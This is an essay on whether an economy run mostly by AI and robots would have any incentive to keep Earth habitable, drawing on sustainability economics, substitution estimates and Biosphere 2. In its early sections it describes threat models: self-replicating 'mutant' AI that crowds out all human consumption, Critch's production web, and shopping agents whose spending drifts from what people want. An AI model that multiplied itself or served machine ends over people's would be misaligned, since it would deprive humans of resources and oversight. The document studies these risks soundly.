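# Would an AI-driven economy have any incentive to keep the Earth habitable for humans?

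## What is being asked, and what would an AI-driven economy be?

People protect ecosystems partly because they depend on them for food, drinking water, breathable air and a bearable climate. Plenty of people would also pay to save a whale they will never see, but dependence carries weight in politics because people don't need any special love of nature to care about it. *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere*, a 2021 paper on how human societies and the living planet shape each other, says it is in humanity's own interest to avoid pushing ecosystems, or the Earth system as a whole, across tipping points.

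Machines don't eat, drink or breathe. Suppose that AI systems and robots came to do most of the world's work and needed little of what ecosystems supply. The self-interested motive to keep the Earth habitable would then weaken in the part of the economy that decides what to build, dig up and burn. Would such an economy contain any other incentive to keep the Earth fit for humans? An incentive here means a reason that actually moves whoever makes the decisions.

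An apple orchard can illustrate four economic terms that help with this question. Natural capital is the stock of ecosystems, soil, water, air, species and minerals that yields benefits over time, and it includes the orchard's soil. Produced capital is the stock of machines, buildings, infrastructure and other assets that people have made, such as the grower's tractor. Ecosystem services are the benefits that ecosystems supply, such as the pollination the grower gets free from wild bees. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party that causes it. If the grower's insecticide drifts and kills a neighbour's honeybees, the neighbour bears a loss that does not appear in the grower's accounts.

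An AI-driven economy would presumably be very rich in produced capital. Economists have long disagreed about how far produced capital can replace natural capital, but automation also raises the question of whether what they provide would still be needed. A pollinating robot can replace bees for someone who wants apples, but a machine that has no use for apples doesn't need them pollinated at all.

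### What "habitable" means

A human-habitable Earth is one where large human populations can live in the open, without sealed life support. If the only survivors were a few thousand people under a dome, the Earth would not count as habitable. The definition is imprecise, since "large" is vague and some regions could become uninhabitable long before others, but it is clear enough to use.

For the Earth to be habitable, the air has to be cool or dry enough for people to shed body heat by sweating, since sweat cools the body only when it evaporates. The usual theoretical limit is a wet-bulb temperature (the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth) of about 35 °C, at which even a healthy person resting in the shade eventually overheats. The old and the ill are in danger sooner. People also need enough oxygen, fresh water within reach and a steady supply of digestible food. Their air, water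 and food can't contain more poison than their bodies can tolerate.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a long survey of research directions by two computer scientists, gives a similar list, with radiation and air pressure added. The question matters because, as Critch and Krueger point out, engineers can already build machines that work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, while people can visit those places only with other machines keeping conditions safe around them.

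Critch and Krueger also point out that people need every item on the list at once, so a big enough change in any one of them is fatal. Each particular route to disaster may be unlikely, but the chance that at least one happens is a good deal higher. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't yield a number, and all these conditions have held together for as long as humans have existed. They also compare an Earth transformed by an arbitrary, unstoppable AI technology with an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly kill anyone who stepped onto it. The comparison seems too strong for an economy, because an economy would start from the Earth as it is and change it gradually, and because Critch and Krueger themselves make the odds depend on how much effort people put into constraining AI beforehand.

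Keeping the Earth habitable for humans is a different aim from keeping wild nature intact. A planet of fields, plantations and fish farms, with most wild species gone, could still feed billions of people. How much wild nature it would need is uncertain, because crops depend on soil organisms, on insects and on rain that forests help to recycle. Life can also thrive where people could not survive. Until roughly 2.4 billion years ago, microbes flourished for about a billion years under an atmosphere with almost no free oxygen, in which a person would have passed out within seconds. A motive to protect "life" or "nature" therefore may or may not protect people.

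The planetary boundaries framework, the best-known gauge of the planet's condition, instead tracks nine processes that regulate the stability of the Earth system. Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed it in 2009. It sets a limit for each process based on conditions in the Holocene, the mild period in which civilizations arose. According to the Planetary Health Check (2026), the yearly assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, humanity has crossed seven of the nine limits: climate, biosphere integrity, land use, freshwater, nutrient flows, ocean acidification and "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals. The institute's announcement on the German science news service idw, *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), reports that all seven overshoots are the largest on record. Only the ozone layer and the global load of airborne particles have improved over the past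 decade. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) lists climate, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and novel entities in the high-risk zone, and the other three crossed boundaries in a zone of increasing risk.

Crossing a boundary does not make the Earth uninhabitable. Seven have been crossed, and some eight billion people live on the planet. *Sounding the Alarm*, a 2016 article on health and global environmental change, explains that the boundaries are set well short of the suspected critical thresholds, with a safety margin of uncertain size. After an assessment found that six had been crossed, the Earth scientist Katherine Richardson told Mongabay, in *New study shows Earth may be past the safe operating space* (2023), that this "isn't a guarantee of disaster" and compared it to a person's blood pressure. High blood pressure raises the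 risk of a heart attack but doesn't determine when one will happen. The scientists who made the assessment also acknowledged that they had no comprehensive theory of where rising risk becomes very high risk.

Another reason not to read the nine boundaries as a test of habitability is that the framework's founders chose processes that people were already modifying. Atmospheric oxygen isn't on the list because nothing people now do comes close to using it up. An economy of machines might affect different processes. The seven boundaries already crossed do show that needing the biosphere has not been enough to make people look after it. Any machine economy should be compared with that record, not with an imagined past in which people protected nature well out of self-interest.

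### Three stages of automation

"AI-driven economy" can mean very different arrangements, and the incentives in them differ according to who works, who owns and who consumes.

In today's economy, people do most of the work, own the firms and consume what the firms sell. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, are tools in that economy.

In a human-owned automated economy, machines do nearly all the work, but humans own them and still do the consuming. Agents might trade with each other all day. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a robot that asks a second robot to do a nearby job and pays it for the time and energy. Before accepting, the second robot checks whether the price is fair by buying information from a third agent, which can see where all the others are.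 No person takes part in any of these exchanges. But if people own the robots and want the job done, the chain still ends with a human customer, and what that customer will pay for still determines what the agents do.

An autonomous machine economy is one in which most trade, investment and consumption is by and for machines. "Consumption" needs stretching a little here: it would cover electricity, chips, spare parts and whatever else machines acquired for their own ends and not for a human buyer. Tomašev and colleagues don't expect agent markets to cut loose in this way. They call a set of linked agent markets a "sandbox economy" and use "permeability" for how far events inside it and events outside it can affect each other, and they regard a completely impermeable one as useless, since the agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses somewhere. That is true if usefulness means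 usefulness to people. An autonomous machine economy is precisely the case where it has stopped meaning that. (Permeability in this sense is also about money and market shocks. However well someone walled off the finances, the machines would go on sharing one atmosphere with everybody else.)

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey chapter on open questions for economists, describes a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes of one way an economy that people built for themselves could stop producing anything for them. In the model, AI is a factor of production that can make either a final good for humans to consume or copies of itself. Some machines are "mutants", which tend to multiply faster than one for one. If buyers can't perfectly tell the mutants from machines that work as intended, prices no longer direct resources to where people want them. The mutants spread,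 and in every stable equilibrium all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, while human consumption falls to zero.

Nobody in that scenario has to want the outcome. The mutants need only a tendency to multiply, not hostility to people or sophisticated goals. The result does depend on imperfect detection, and nobody knows how well owners could identify such machines in practice. The scenario is a theoretical possibility with no estimated probability.

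Hadfield and Koh also describe a milder case, between human ownership and machine autonomy. AI agents may shop on people's behalf, and nobody can specify a person's preferences completely. Small, unrelated mistakes by the agents cancel out in a large market, but if the mistakes all go in the same direction, or a third party manipulates the agents' choices, prices can stop reflecting what people want. Humans could then nominally own the economy while its spending drifted towards something no human had chosen, as in Critch's "production web" scenario, where automated companies come to deal mainly with one another.

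As of late 2026, the world is well short of even a human-owned automated economy, though the gap is narrowing. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models the regular work of their employer, the research group Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. They judged the results by the standards they would apply to a human colleague. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. AI had failed every task in an earlier, smaller trial by another Epoch researcher. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two newer ones in the title, and none met the group's standard for an employee. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that AI can take over 65% of a job, because someone still has to find and fix what it got wrong.

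Hiring has begun to respond to AI. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) uses 34.8 million job postings by listed US companies and estimates each firm's exposure to AI agents from how closely its share price moved with weekly use of such agents. One standard deviation more exposure predicted 2.11 percent lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.20 percent lower over nine. The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs and was not statistically significant for senior ones. The exposure measure is indirect, although it agrees with what firms report about deploying AI, and a drop in postings may not mean an equal drop in jobs. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for freelance projects that involve AI. Demand for human work is therefore shifting as well as shrinking,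 at least in the work these two studies cover.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns work at a computer. Robots weld, sort and carry in factories and warehouses designed for them, but people still do most of the world's building, repairing, harvesting and nursing. Tomašev and colleagues treated robots hiring one another as a prospect that depends on further advances in robotics. Physical work matters here because an economy that needs people to mine its ore or repair its power lines also needs those people to be fed.

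### Four possible reasons to preserve a habitable Earth

If machines took over most of the work, four things might still keep the planet habitable. They could operate together, but each would protect only as much of the Earth as it gave someone a reason to protect, and that might be less than people need.

- Machines need the biosphere. Computers, robots and the industries that supply them might themselves depend on fresh water, a stable climate or living organisms, in which case looking after those things would be ordinary maintenance.
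- Human owners pay for it. People who own the machines could spend their income on clean air and a tolerable climate as they spend it on anything else. This presupposes that people still hold the purchasing power, as they would in a human-owned automated economy.
- AI systems value it. They might care about human beings or about living things for their own sake, whether because developers trained them to or for some other reason. Such values would count for most where no human was paying or supervising.
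- Rules compel it. Laws, taxes, liability or treaties could make damage costly or forbid it outright, whatever the machines and their owners happened to want, provided that someone was still able to enforce them.

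## What do weak and strong sustainability say?

Economists have argued since the 1970s over whether people leave their descendants worse off when they use up nature and build machines, such as robots that pollinate apple trees. Weak sustainability is the view that it is enough to keep total capital from falling, whatever the mix of natural and produced capital. Strong sustainability is the view that people must maintain natural capital itself, or at least its critical part, because nothing can replace it.

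Weak and strong sustainability both assume that the economy wants what nature supplies. The economists who built the theory had little reason to doubt this, since every economy they knew existed to feed, house and please human beings. On that assumption, how far self-interest protects the Earth should depend on whether machines can replace most of what nature does. If they can, an economy can run nature down and carry on; otherwise, wrecking nature would wreck the economy too, so whoever runs it has a reason to stop.

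### Solow, Hartwick and the case for replacement

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book based on computer simulations, forecast a catastrophe within about a century if growth continued on its existing trends. The American economist Robert Solow read it and turned to economic theory to examine the problem. Solow (1974), in *La economía de los recursos o los recursos de la economía*, the Spanish text of a lecture printed that year in the *American Economic Review*, argues that the outcome depends on technical progress and on how easily labour and produced capital can replace resources such as oil and copper. If replacement is very easy, running out of a resource is not a catastrophe. If there is a hard limit to output per tonne of the resource, and the economy is already close to it, catastrophe is inevitable.

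For cases between those extremes, Solow showed that a constant population can maintain some constant level of consumption for ever, even with no technical progress, if two conditions hold. The elasticity of substitution (σ, a measure of how easily one input can replace another) must be at least 1, and a 1% increase in produced capital must raise output by more than a 1% increase in the resource does. Otherwise the highest level of consumption that can last for ever is zero. Solow found the little available evidence favourable, but admitted that economists knew very little about whether the world met these conditions.

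In *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources* (1977), the Canadian economist John Hartwick worked out how a society could keep consumption per head constant while using up an exhaustible resource. Under Hartwick's rule, the society invests all the rent from the resource in produced capital, such as machines. Rent is what remains of the resource's price after the cost of extracting it. If a mine spends $60 extracting copper that sells for $100, the rent is $40, and the society invests all of it and consumes none. As Hartwick describes it, the society then lives off the current flow from machines and labour. In a 1992 talk, *An almost practical step toward sustainability*, Solow concluded that "the cardinal sin is not mining; it is consuming the rents from mining."

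The rule depends on demanding assumptions, which Asheim and Buchholz (2000) list in *The Hartwick Rule*: a constant population, unchanging technology, and efficient markets with a correct price for every kind of capital, including environmental capital. They also show that a society can follow the rule for a time while consuming more than it can sustain. The rule applies even where machines are useless without nature, they explain, contrary to the common belief that it presupposes easy substitution. In that case, the right investment may be in nature. They borrow an analogy from the economist Richard Norgaard, in which the descendants of a society that lives by harvesting a forest may gain more if it lets the trees grow than if it accumulates more saws.

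The rule also doesn't give anyone a reason to follow it. Hartwick proved what happens if a society invests its rents, but a mine owner who would rather spend the $40 can spend it. Weak and strong sustainability are likewise standards for judging an economy, and they influence it only when somebody with power adopts them.

Solow argued that people owe the future a general capacity to produce well-being, not any particular thing, apart from a few irreplaceable assets such as Yosemite. On this view, copper matters for what it does, so anything that does the same job can replace it. The argument is persuasive for copper, but Solow chose minerals as his main example partly because they are the easy case. He expected the environment to be harder because much of it has no market price. A fair amount of the later debate is about whether the same reasoning applies to the climate.

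### Daly's cake and critical natural capital

Herman Daly, a founder of ecological economics, thought substitution failed even for the copper seam. Daly (2006), in *Sustainable Development*, complains that economists' usual production formulas multiply resources by labour and capital, so output can be maintained while resources shrink almost to nothing, as long as the other two grow enough. By that arithmetic, a baker could make a 100-pound cake from a pound of ingredients, given enough cooks and a big enough oven. Daly argues that labour and capital transform resources into products. One transforming agent can replace another, as a mixer replaces a cook, and one material can replace another, as aluminium replaces copper. But a mixer can't replace flour, except by wasting a little less of it. Produced and natural capital are therefore mainly complements, like the saws and the trees.

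Joseph Stiglitz, whose models Daly had attacked along with Solow's, answered an earlier version of the charge. In *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, Stiglitz (1997) replied that Daly had misunderstood what analytic models of this kind are for. Solow had also recognized physical limits, pointing out in his 1974 lecture that recycling a kilo of copper never yields a full kilo.

The cake argument is very strong for matter and energy but weaker for services. A treatment plant can do some of the water cleaning that a wetland does, and no physical law forbids it. Daly allows in a footnote that new technologies might provide the same service from quite different resources, but he counts that as a new production function, not substitution within the old one. This distinction doesn't affect whether the wetland survives, because a developer can drain it either way.

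Daly groups human bodies, livestock, machines and buildings together because they all last only by taking in useful matter and energy and discharging waste, a flow he calls throughput. A machine economy would need throughput too, but it might get the matter and energy from sunlight, rock and seawater. It therefore doesn't follow from Daly's argument that machines would need a living planet.

Most defenders of strong sustainability ask people to keep critical natural capital, the part of nature whose functions are essential and have no adequate substitute. They don't ask people to keep every piece of nature intact, which would be impossible. Ekins, Simon and colleagues (2003), in *A framework for the practical application of the concepts of critical natural capital*, give a procedure for identifying critical natural capital. An analyst starts with the characteristics of some natural capital,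 works out which environmental functions they make possible, and assesses how important those functions are to humans and the biosphere. From that, the analyst derives a standard and compares it with the present state of the environment to find the "sustainability gap" to close. Qasim (2018), in *Some Links between Sustainability and Well-Being*, combines this with the weak view by allowing people to trade one kind of capital for another within the limits set by strong sustainability.

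This compromise is sensible, but which functions count as critical depends on whose needs are considered. Any list drawn up for people would include breathable air, while a list for machines might include cooling water, metal ores and a reliable source of power, and leave out pollinators. Ekins and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty by counting a function's importance to the biosphere as well as to humans, but someone still has to choose to value both.

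After fifty years the two schools have not converged. In *Resources, the environment, and economic growth*, a chapter in the latest edition of his book on the dispute, Neumayer (2025) argues that the disagreement rests on beliefs about future substitution and technical progress that nobody can falsify. If engineers fail to replace some natural function, an optimist can say they haven't managed it yet, and if they succeed, a pessimist can say the next one will be harder. Neumayer concludes that no one can conclusively prove either view, and that environmental outcomes depend heavily on policy rather than following almost automatically from growth. He is probably right about the two views as wholes, but narrower claims can be tested, such as how well fertilizer makes up for lost soil on a given farm today.

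### Substitutability and dependence

Economists often express the disagreement with a single formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- Y is output, everything the economy produces in a year.
- K is produced capital. In an automated economy it includes the robots and computers that do the work, so the formula can do without a separate term for labour.
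- N is natural capital, standing here for the flow of services it supplies.
- a is the weight on produced capital, a number between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − a as the weight on nature. If K, N and Y all start at 1, a weight on nature of 0.5 means that losing the first 1 percent of N costs about 0.5 percent of output.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution. If nature becomes 1 percent dearer relative to machines, cost-cutting producers raise their ratio of machines to nature by about σ percent.
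- ρ is only σ rewritten in the form the arithmetic needs. It is 0.5 when σ is 2 and −1 when σ is 0.5. When σ is exactly 1, ρ is zero and the formula can't be used as it stands, but it approaches the simpler K^a × N^(1−a), the "Cobb-Douglas" form that Hartwick used.

K, N and Y all start at 1, and K and N each have a weight of 0.5. If N is halved, how much produced capital would bring output back to 1?

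At σ = 2, K must rise to about 1.67, so the economy needs two-thirds more machinery. At σ = 1, it needs twice as much. At σ = 0.5, no amount of machinery is enough. The formula then becomes Y = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/N), and with N at 0.5 the nature term equals 1. Output can return to 1 only if the machine term falls to zero, which would take infinite K. In this formula, the weak and strong views differ only in the value of σ.

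If σ stays at 0.5, the pessimistic value, but nature's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05, K has to rise only to about 1.06 to restore output after the same halving of N. About 6 percent more machines now fully offset a loss that no quantity of machines could offset at the higher weight, even though nature is exactly as hard to replace as before. The table gives the K that restores output in each case.

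| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Weight on nature 0.5 | Weight on nature 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | no finite amount | 1.06 |

Substitutability (σ) describes how well a machine can do a bee's job, while dependence (the weight) describes how much of the economy's output requires that job. In the right-hand column, where dependence is low, σ hardly matters. Solow and Daly's whole debate is about movement up and down the left-hand column, whereas automation could move the economy from left to right. For example, if machines stopped producing apples because few of their customers ate, the economy would depend less on pollination even if pollinating robots had not improved.

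The two won't be so separate in real economies. An economy that stopped producing food would have a different mix of products, and the average σ across that mix might change too. The numbers are also illustrative, and nobody knows what nature's weight in a machine economy would be. It might not be tiny if chip factories and power stations turned out to depend on ecosystems in ways their designers had overlooked.

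A small weight on nature also delays the point at which machines can no longer make up for its loss, but doesn't remove that limit. With σ at 0.5 and nature's weight at 0.05, an economy that has lost 90 percent of N needs K of 1.9, and one that has lost 94 percent needs 5.7. At a loss of 95 percent, no quantity of machines is enough. With a weight of 0.5, the economy reaches the same limit after losing half of N. Self-interest would therefore still limit how much of nature a machine economy destroyed, but that limit might lie far beyond the point at which people could no longer live outdoors.

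The same limit explains why Solow's dividing line is at σ = 1. Below that value, the output from a tonne of ore has a ceiling, however many machines work on it. A finite stock of ore then yields a finite total of output, so no constant yearly output above zero can last forever. A smaller weight on the ore raises the ceiling and makes the stock last longer, but total output is still finite.

Living nature can regrow, so unlike ore it can recover from extraction, up to a point. *Revisiting Sustainability Under Ecological Limits* (Zambrano-Monserrate, 2025) adds regrowth to the formula and simulates the economy over time. Even with high substitutability, output eventually declines if nature regenerates too slowly. In the baseline run, the economy overshoots and collapses, while steadily reducing extraction prevents a collapse within the simulated period. These results follow partly from the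 model's built-in penalty for depletion near critical thresholds. Still, they are a useful warning against assuming that a high σ makes any rate of depletion safe.

### Output and human welfare

So far we have treated N as an input to production, but people also benefit from nature directly, such as when they breathe clean air or sleep on a cool summer night. There are therefore two questions about whether produced capital can replace natural capital. Substitution in production concerns whether a machine can replace bees in growing apples. Substitution in welfare concerns whether more apples, or more of anything else for sale, can compensate people for living in a hotter and dirtier place. An economy could be very good at substitution in production even if it had almost no ability to substitute for nature in welfare.

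The formula can also describe a person's welfare, which here depends on consumption and the surrounding environment, with equal weights, σ at 0.5 and everything starting at 1. Suppose the machine economy from the table, with its weight of 0.05 on nature, halves its natural capital and adds 6 percent more machines. Output returns to 1, so output statistics would show no loss. If people's surroundings have also deteriorated by half, their welfare falls to about 0.67 even with consumption unchanged, and no finite increase in consumption would fully restore it.

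That calculation is generous because it assumes that people still receive the output. In a human-owned automated economy they would, and as its customers and owners they might pay to prevent their own losses. In an autonomous machine economy, most of the output would go to machines, and in Hadfield and Koh's "mutant" model, people would end up with none of it.

Both schools designed their standards with people in mind. Solow wants to preserve the capacity to produce what posterity will enjoy. Daly is a partial exception, because he rejects utility, the economist's term for well-being, as a standard. He argues that nobody can measure or bequeath it, and wants each generation to pass on an undiminished capacity for throughput instead. But even Daly says that a long-lasting society is no good unless life in it is enjoyable. Sustaining output that no longer serves people would therefore satisfy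 neither Solow nor Daly, even if machines could provably sustain it for ever.

Keeping people well off is also different from keeping the Earth habitable. Suppose billions of people lived contentedly in sealed, air-conditioned cities on a planet where going outside would kill them. The Earth would no longer be habitable in the sense used here, but a consistent believer in weak sustainability might approve, provided the cities were secure and their inhabitants were as well off as their grandparents. Strong sustainability forbids this exchange, partly as a matter of prudence, because people who depended on machines for a survivable climate would die if the machines broke or their operator lost interest in running them.

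### Would wealth accounts reveal the loss?

A record of wealth might show damage that output figures miss. A country that fells its forests raises this year's income but ends the year with less forest, and a proper balance sheet would include that loss. In the 1990s, David Pearce and Giles Atkinson turned this idea into a test. A country passes if its savings at least cover the depreciation of its produced capital plus the loss of its natural capital.

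Official statistics have moved some way in this direction. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP, makes natural capital a separate asset class. In *Issue paper on Natural capital*, Femia, Grammatikopoulou and colleagues examined the draft for a United Nations expert group on environmental accounting. They point out that the draft treats past development as sustainable if total wealth, adjusted for inflation, has not declined, which is the test for weak sustainability.

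The main accounts also leave out much of what keeps people alive. Land, minerals, energy, timber, fish and water count as natural resources if somebody owns them and can expect to profit. Ecosystems appear in the new classification, but more or less as a placeholder, outside the main sequence of accounts. The previous version, from 2008, excluded the atmosphere and the high seas because no one can exercise ownership over them. Under these rules, a country could damage the climate, which is about as critical as any natural capital, without recording any loss.

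Better coverage would still leave a problem with prices. In the earlier economy with equal weights, σ at 0.5 and K, N and Y all at 1, an extra unit of machinery or nature adds output at a rate of 0.5, so an accountant would value them equally. If N then falls by half a unit and K rises by half a unit, the accounts show no net loss, but output falls to 0.75. The accountant used the price of nature when it was plentiful to value a loss that made it scarce. Someone who revised the price continually would see it rise as N shrank and would notice that the added machinery was not making up for the lost nature. This is why Asheim and Buchholz insist on correct prices at every moment, and why Solow conceded that estimating them takes a certain amount of guesswork.

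In a machine economy, even perfectly up-to-date market prices could be wrong. Femia and colleagues stress that markets reflect the wishes of those who can pay. If machines did most of the buying, prices would mainly reflect what nature was worth to machines. Farmland might become more valuable as a site for solar panels and data centres than it ever was for growing wheat. The accounts would then record an increase in natural capital even though the land no longer produced food.

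An accountant could avoid this problem by valuing everything according to what it does for humans, regardless of who is buying. Damage to the last tolerable climate would then carry an enormous cost, which no plausible number of new data centres would offset. But no market sets such prices, so somebody has to estimate them and defend the estimates against people who would profit from lower ones.

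The environment is easier to measure in physical units than in money. South Africa's natural capital accounts, which Femia and colleagues cite, start with quantities such as the area of an ecosystem still in natural condition or the volume of water a catchment yields, and convert them to money only where that helps. *A single indicator of strong sustainability for development* (Ekins, Milligan and Usubiaga-Liaño, 2020) proposes a national indicator based on strong sustainability. Solow, following the Swedish economist Karl-Göran Mäler, also accepted that people would have to keep relying on physical indicators to judge how an economy treats its environment. For example, a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C is dangerous to people regardless of the land's price or who is buying it.

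## How far has produced capital replaced natural capital?

Economists have tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution in the production function above, since the 1973 oil crisis, when they wanted to know whether factories could cope with expensive energy by buying better equipment. Most of their estimates cover fuel, materials and farmland, because prices and statistics exist for those, and hardly any cover the conditions that let people live outdoors.

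### Estimates of the elasticity

*Is Natural Capital Really Substitutable?* (Cohen, Hepburn and Teytelboym, 2018; journal version 2019) gathers estimates from about twenty studies. The estimates of σ range from −0.09 to 3.78 between produced capital and energy, and from −0.08 to more than 24 between labour and materials. A value of 24 would mean that a 1 percent rise in the price of materials led firms to use about 24 percent more labour for each unit of material, which is hard to believe for any factory.

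In the 1970s, economists disagreed about whether machinery and energy were substitutes or complements. Part of the trouble was a measure that swings widely when an input is a very small share of costs, and energy was under 3 percent of costs in most industries. In 1995, Thompson and Taylor reworked the results using the ratio of capital to energy and found that the two were substitutes in 144 of 148 cases. However, this literature counts any σ above zero as substitution, while Solow's economy needs a σ of at least 1, and many of the estimates are lower.

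Cohen and colleagues give nine reasons to distrust most of the numbers. One is that many studies use totals for a whole country or industry. If energy use falls relative to machinery, we can't tell from the totals whether factories substituted other inputs for energy or customers switched to goods that need less of it.

A resource's price affects how much of it industry uses, and that use affects the price, but most of the studies don't separate the two effects. In comparisons between countries, the effects of regulation can look like the effects of prices. Many studies also assume that σ stayed the same for decades, but in Canadian industry some elasticities tripled between the 1960s and the early 2000s.

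Cohen and colleagues consider only two studies reasonably reliable. One, by Dissou and Ghazal, covers Canadian cement and primary metals from 1961 to 2003. Its estimates of substitution between capital and energy lie between 0.13 and 0.69, allowing for statistical error, so neither industry could easily have adapted to a large rise in energy prices. The other, by Papageorgiou, Saam and Schulte, covers 26 countries and finds that clean and dirty energy replace each other fairly well. This finding is useful for climate policy, but it compares two ways of making electricity or heat, such as wind turbines and coal plants, and is not evidence about whether anything can replace a forest.

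With so few good estimates, Cohen and colleagues turned to engineering studies of industrial energy and farmland. In rich countries, makers of paper, steel and cement cut the energy they used per tonne by roughly 1 to 1.5 percent a year. American cement makers, for example, cut theirs by 30 percent between 1970 and 1997. But industrial energy use worldwide rose by 79 percent between 1973 and 2014, because people bought more goods.

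Farmers have done better at replacing land. They have used fertilizer, irrigation, machinery and new crop varieties to more than double the grain they get from a hectare since 1960. But yields of the four main crops were recently growing by only 0.9 to 1.6 percent a year, and doubling production by 2050 without new fields would take 2.4 percent. More fertilizer won't help much where farmers already use a lot, since crops take up only 30 to 50 percent of its nitrogen.

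Cohen and colleagues conclude that substitutability in both cases is "low to moderate". That seems fair for the technology they studied, but it depends partly on a demanding test. They count a sector as truly replacing nature only if its savings outpace growth in demand. A cement industry could be very good at replacing energy with equipment and still fail if demand for cement grew faster than its energy savings.

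Studies that compare whole countries tend to give higher figures. In *How Substitutable is Natural Capital?*, Markandya and Pedroso (2005) fitted a production function with several layers so that σ could differ between natural resources. In the 2007 journal version, which covers 67 countries, they estimate σ at 0.48 between energy and a bundle of produced and human capital, and at 1.14 between land and the same bundle. Solow's dividing line is σ = 1, so the energy estimate fits Daly's view and the land estimate narrowly fits Solow's. Cohen and colleagues fault the study for relying on national data from a short period and trying only one form of production function.

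*Beneath the Trees* (Benmir, Mori and colleagues, 2025) used World Bank wealth data for 1995 to 2018 and found σ of about 1.74, with other methods giving 1.65 to 1.79. That would support Solow's view for the whole economy, but there are good reasons to doubt it. The main equation has a single σ for six inputs (machines, workers, energy, minerals, cropland and forest services), so it treats forests and mines as equally replaceable. It also measures cropland and forests in dollars, so if farmland becomes scarce and its price rises, a country can lose fields while its recorded stock of cropland holds steady. The paper describes its results as associations, not as evidence of cause and effect.

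The disagreement is large enough to matter. The table uses the economy from the earlier example, with equal weights on machines and nature, and again halves its natural capital. It shows the amount of produced capital, starting from 1, needed to restore output to its previous level.

| Estimate | σ | Produced capital that restores output |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in Canadian metals and cement, top of the range | 0.69 | 2.8 |
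| Energy, 67 countries | 0.48 | no finite amount |
| Land, 67 countries | 1.14 | 1.9 |
| Six inputs together (Benmir and colleagues) | 1.74 | 1.7 |

These are illustrations, since nobody has shown that nature's weight is one half or that σ would stay constant through such a loss. The second assumption is especially doubtful because economists can estimate σ only from past changes, and firms have rarely faced a severe shortage of any natural capital. Cohen and colleagues point out that a fishcake maker can use less fish and more breadcrumbs while there are still fish, but loses that choice once the species is extinct. They also note that firms typically pay too little, or nothing, to use the atmosphere, the oceans or wild species, and without proper prices economists have little to estimate σ from.

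### Models of ecosystem loss

Another approach estimates what would happen to the economy if an ecosystem stopped working. Economists usually do this with a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations for how every industry, household and government responds to a change. To study the loss of wild bees, a modeller looks up how much of each crop's yield depends on pollination, cuts farm productivity by that amount and uses the model to calculate how prices, trade and production adjust.

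Estimates of the economic damage from ecosystem collapse can look surprisingly small. *The Economic Case for Nature*, a 2021 World Bank report, modelled a collapse of wild pollination, sea fisheries and timber from native forests. In the model, world GDP in 2030 was 2.3 percent lower than it would have been without the collapse, though the loss in sub-Saharan Africa was close to 10 percent.

Much of the explanation is what such models leave out. In their July 2026 review, *The integration of ecosystem services into computable general equilibrium modeling*, Marques, Banerjee and colleagues found that modellers often include fish and timber, which have market prices, but much less often include the services that regulate the environment. Most studies look at one service at a time, often in one region. Even a global model that combined six services left out pest control, clean air and the breakdown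 of waste. The models also usually include the harm that ecosystem damage does to the economy, but not the further damage that the economy's response does to the ecosystem. Marques and colleagues therefore regard the existing loss estimates as conservative. They also report that modellers often have to use default values for σ, so how well machines replace nature in these models is partly an assumption.

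GDP is also a poor measure of how badly people need something. Farming is only a few percent of world GDP, but nobody could live without food. If harvests failed, food prices would soar and farming's share of GDP would rise, so its small share today doesn't show that losing harvests would do little harm.

### Attempts to replace whole ecosystems

Engineers have tried to build a small replacement for the biosphere. Biosphere 2, a glass and steel enclosure of about 1.3 hectares in Arizona, contains a miniature rainforest, savanna, marsh, desert, ocean and farm. Its private backers spent roughly $200 million on it. In September 1991, eight people went in for two years, during which they were supposed to live on the air, water and food it produced.

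Within sixteen months the oxygen in the air had fallen from about 21 percent to about 14 percent, and the managers had to pump more in from outside. The builders had filled the farm with rich soil, whose microbes used up oxygen faster than the plants could make it. The microbes gave off carbon dioxide, which plants would normally have turned back into oxygen, but bare concrete absorbed much of it. Of the 25 vertebrate species the builders had introduced, 19 died out, and so did all the pollinating insects. The crew stayed for the full two years but were hungry for much of that time. In 1996 the biologists David Tilman and Joel Cohen concluded in *Science* that nobody yet knew how to engineer the life-support services that natural ecosystems supply for free.

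Construction alone cost about $25 million per person, and the enclosure also drew its power from outside. But one trial is weak evidence that such a system can't work. A second crew lived inside for about six months in 1994, after workers had sealed the concrete, and didn't need extra oxygen. The mistakes were fixable, but it is worrying that capable people with a large budget hadn't foreseen them in a system far simpler than the Earth.

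Later projects with more modest goals have done better. On the International Space Station, machines split water to make oxygen, and NASA announced in 2023 that its equipment could recover 98 percent of the crew's water, including sweat and urine, but the food still comes from Earth. In Beijing, eight volunteers took turns living four at a time in a sealed laboratory called Lunar Palace 1, during a 370-day experiment that ended in 2018. Its operators reported that plants, microbes and equipment together recycled about 98 percent of the materials the crew needed. So sealed life support can work for a few people for a year, at least if staff outside supply the power.

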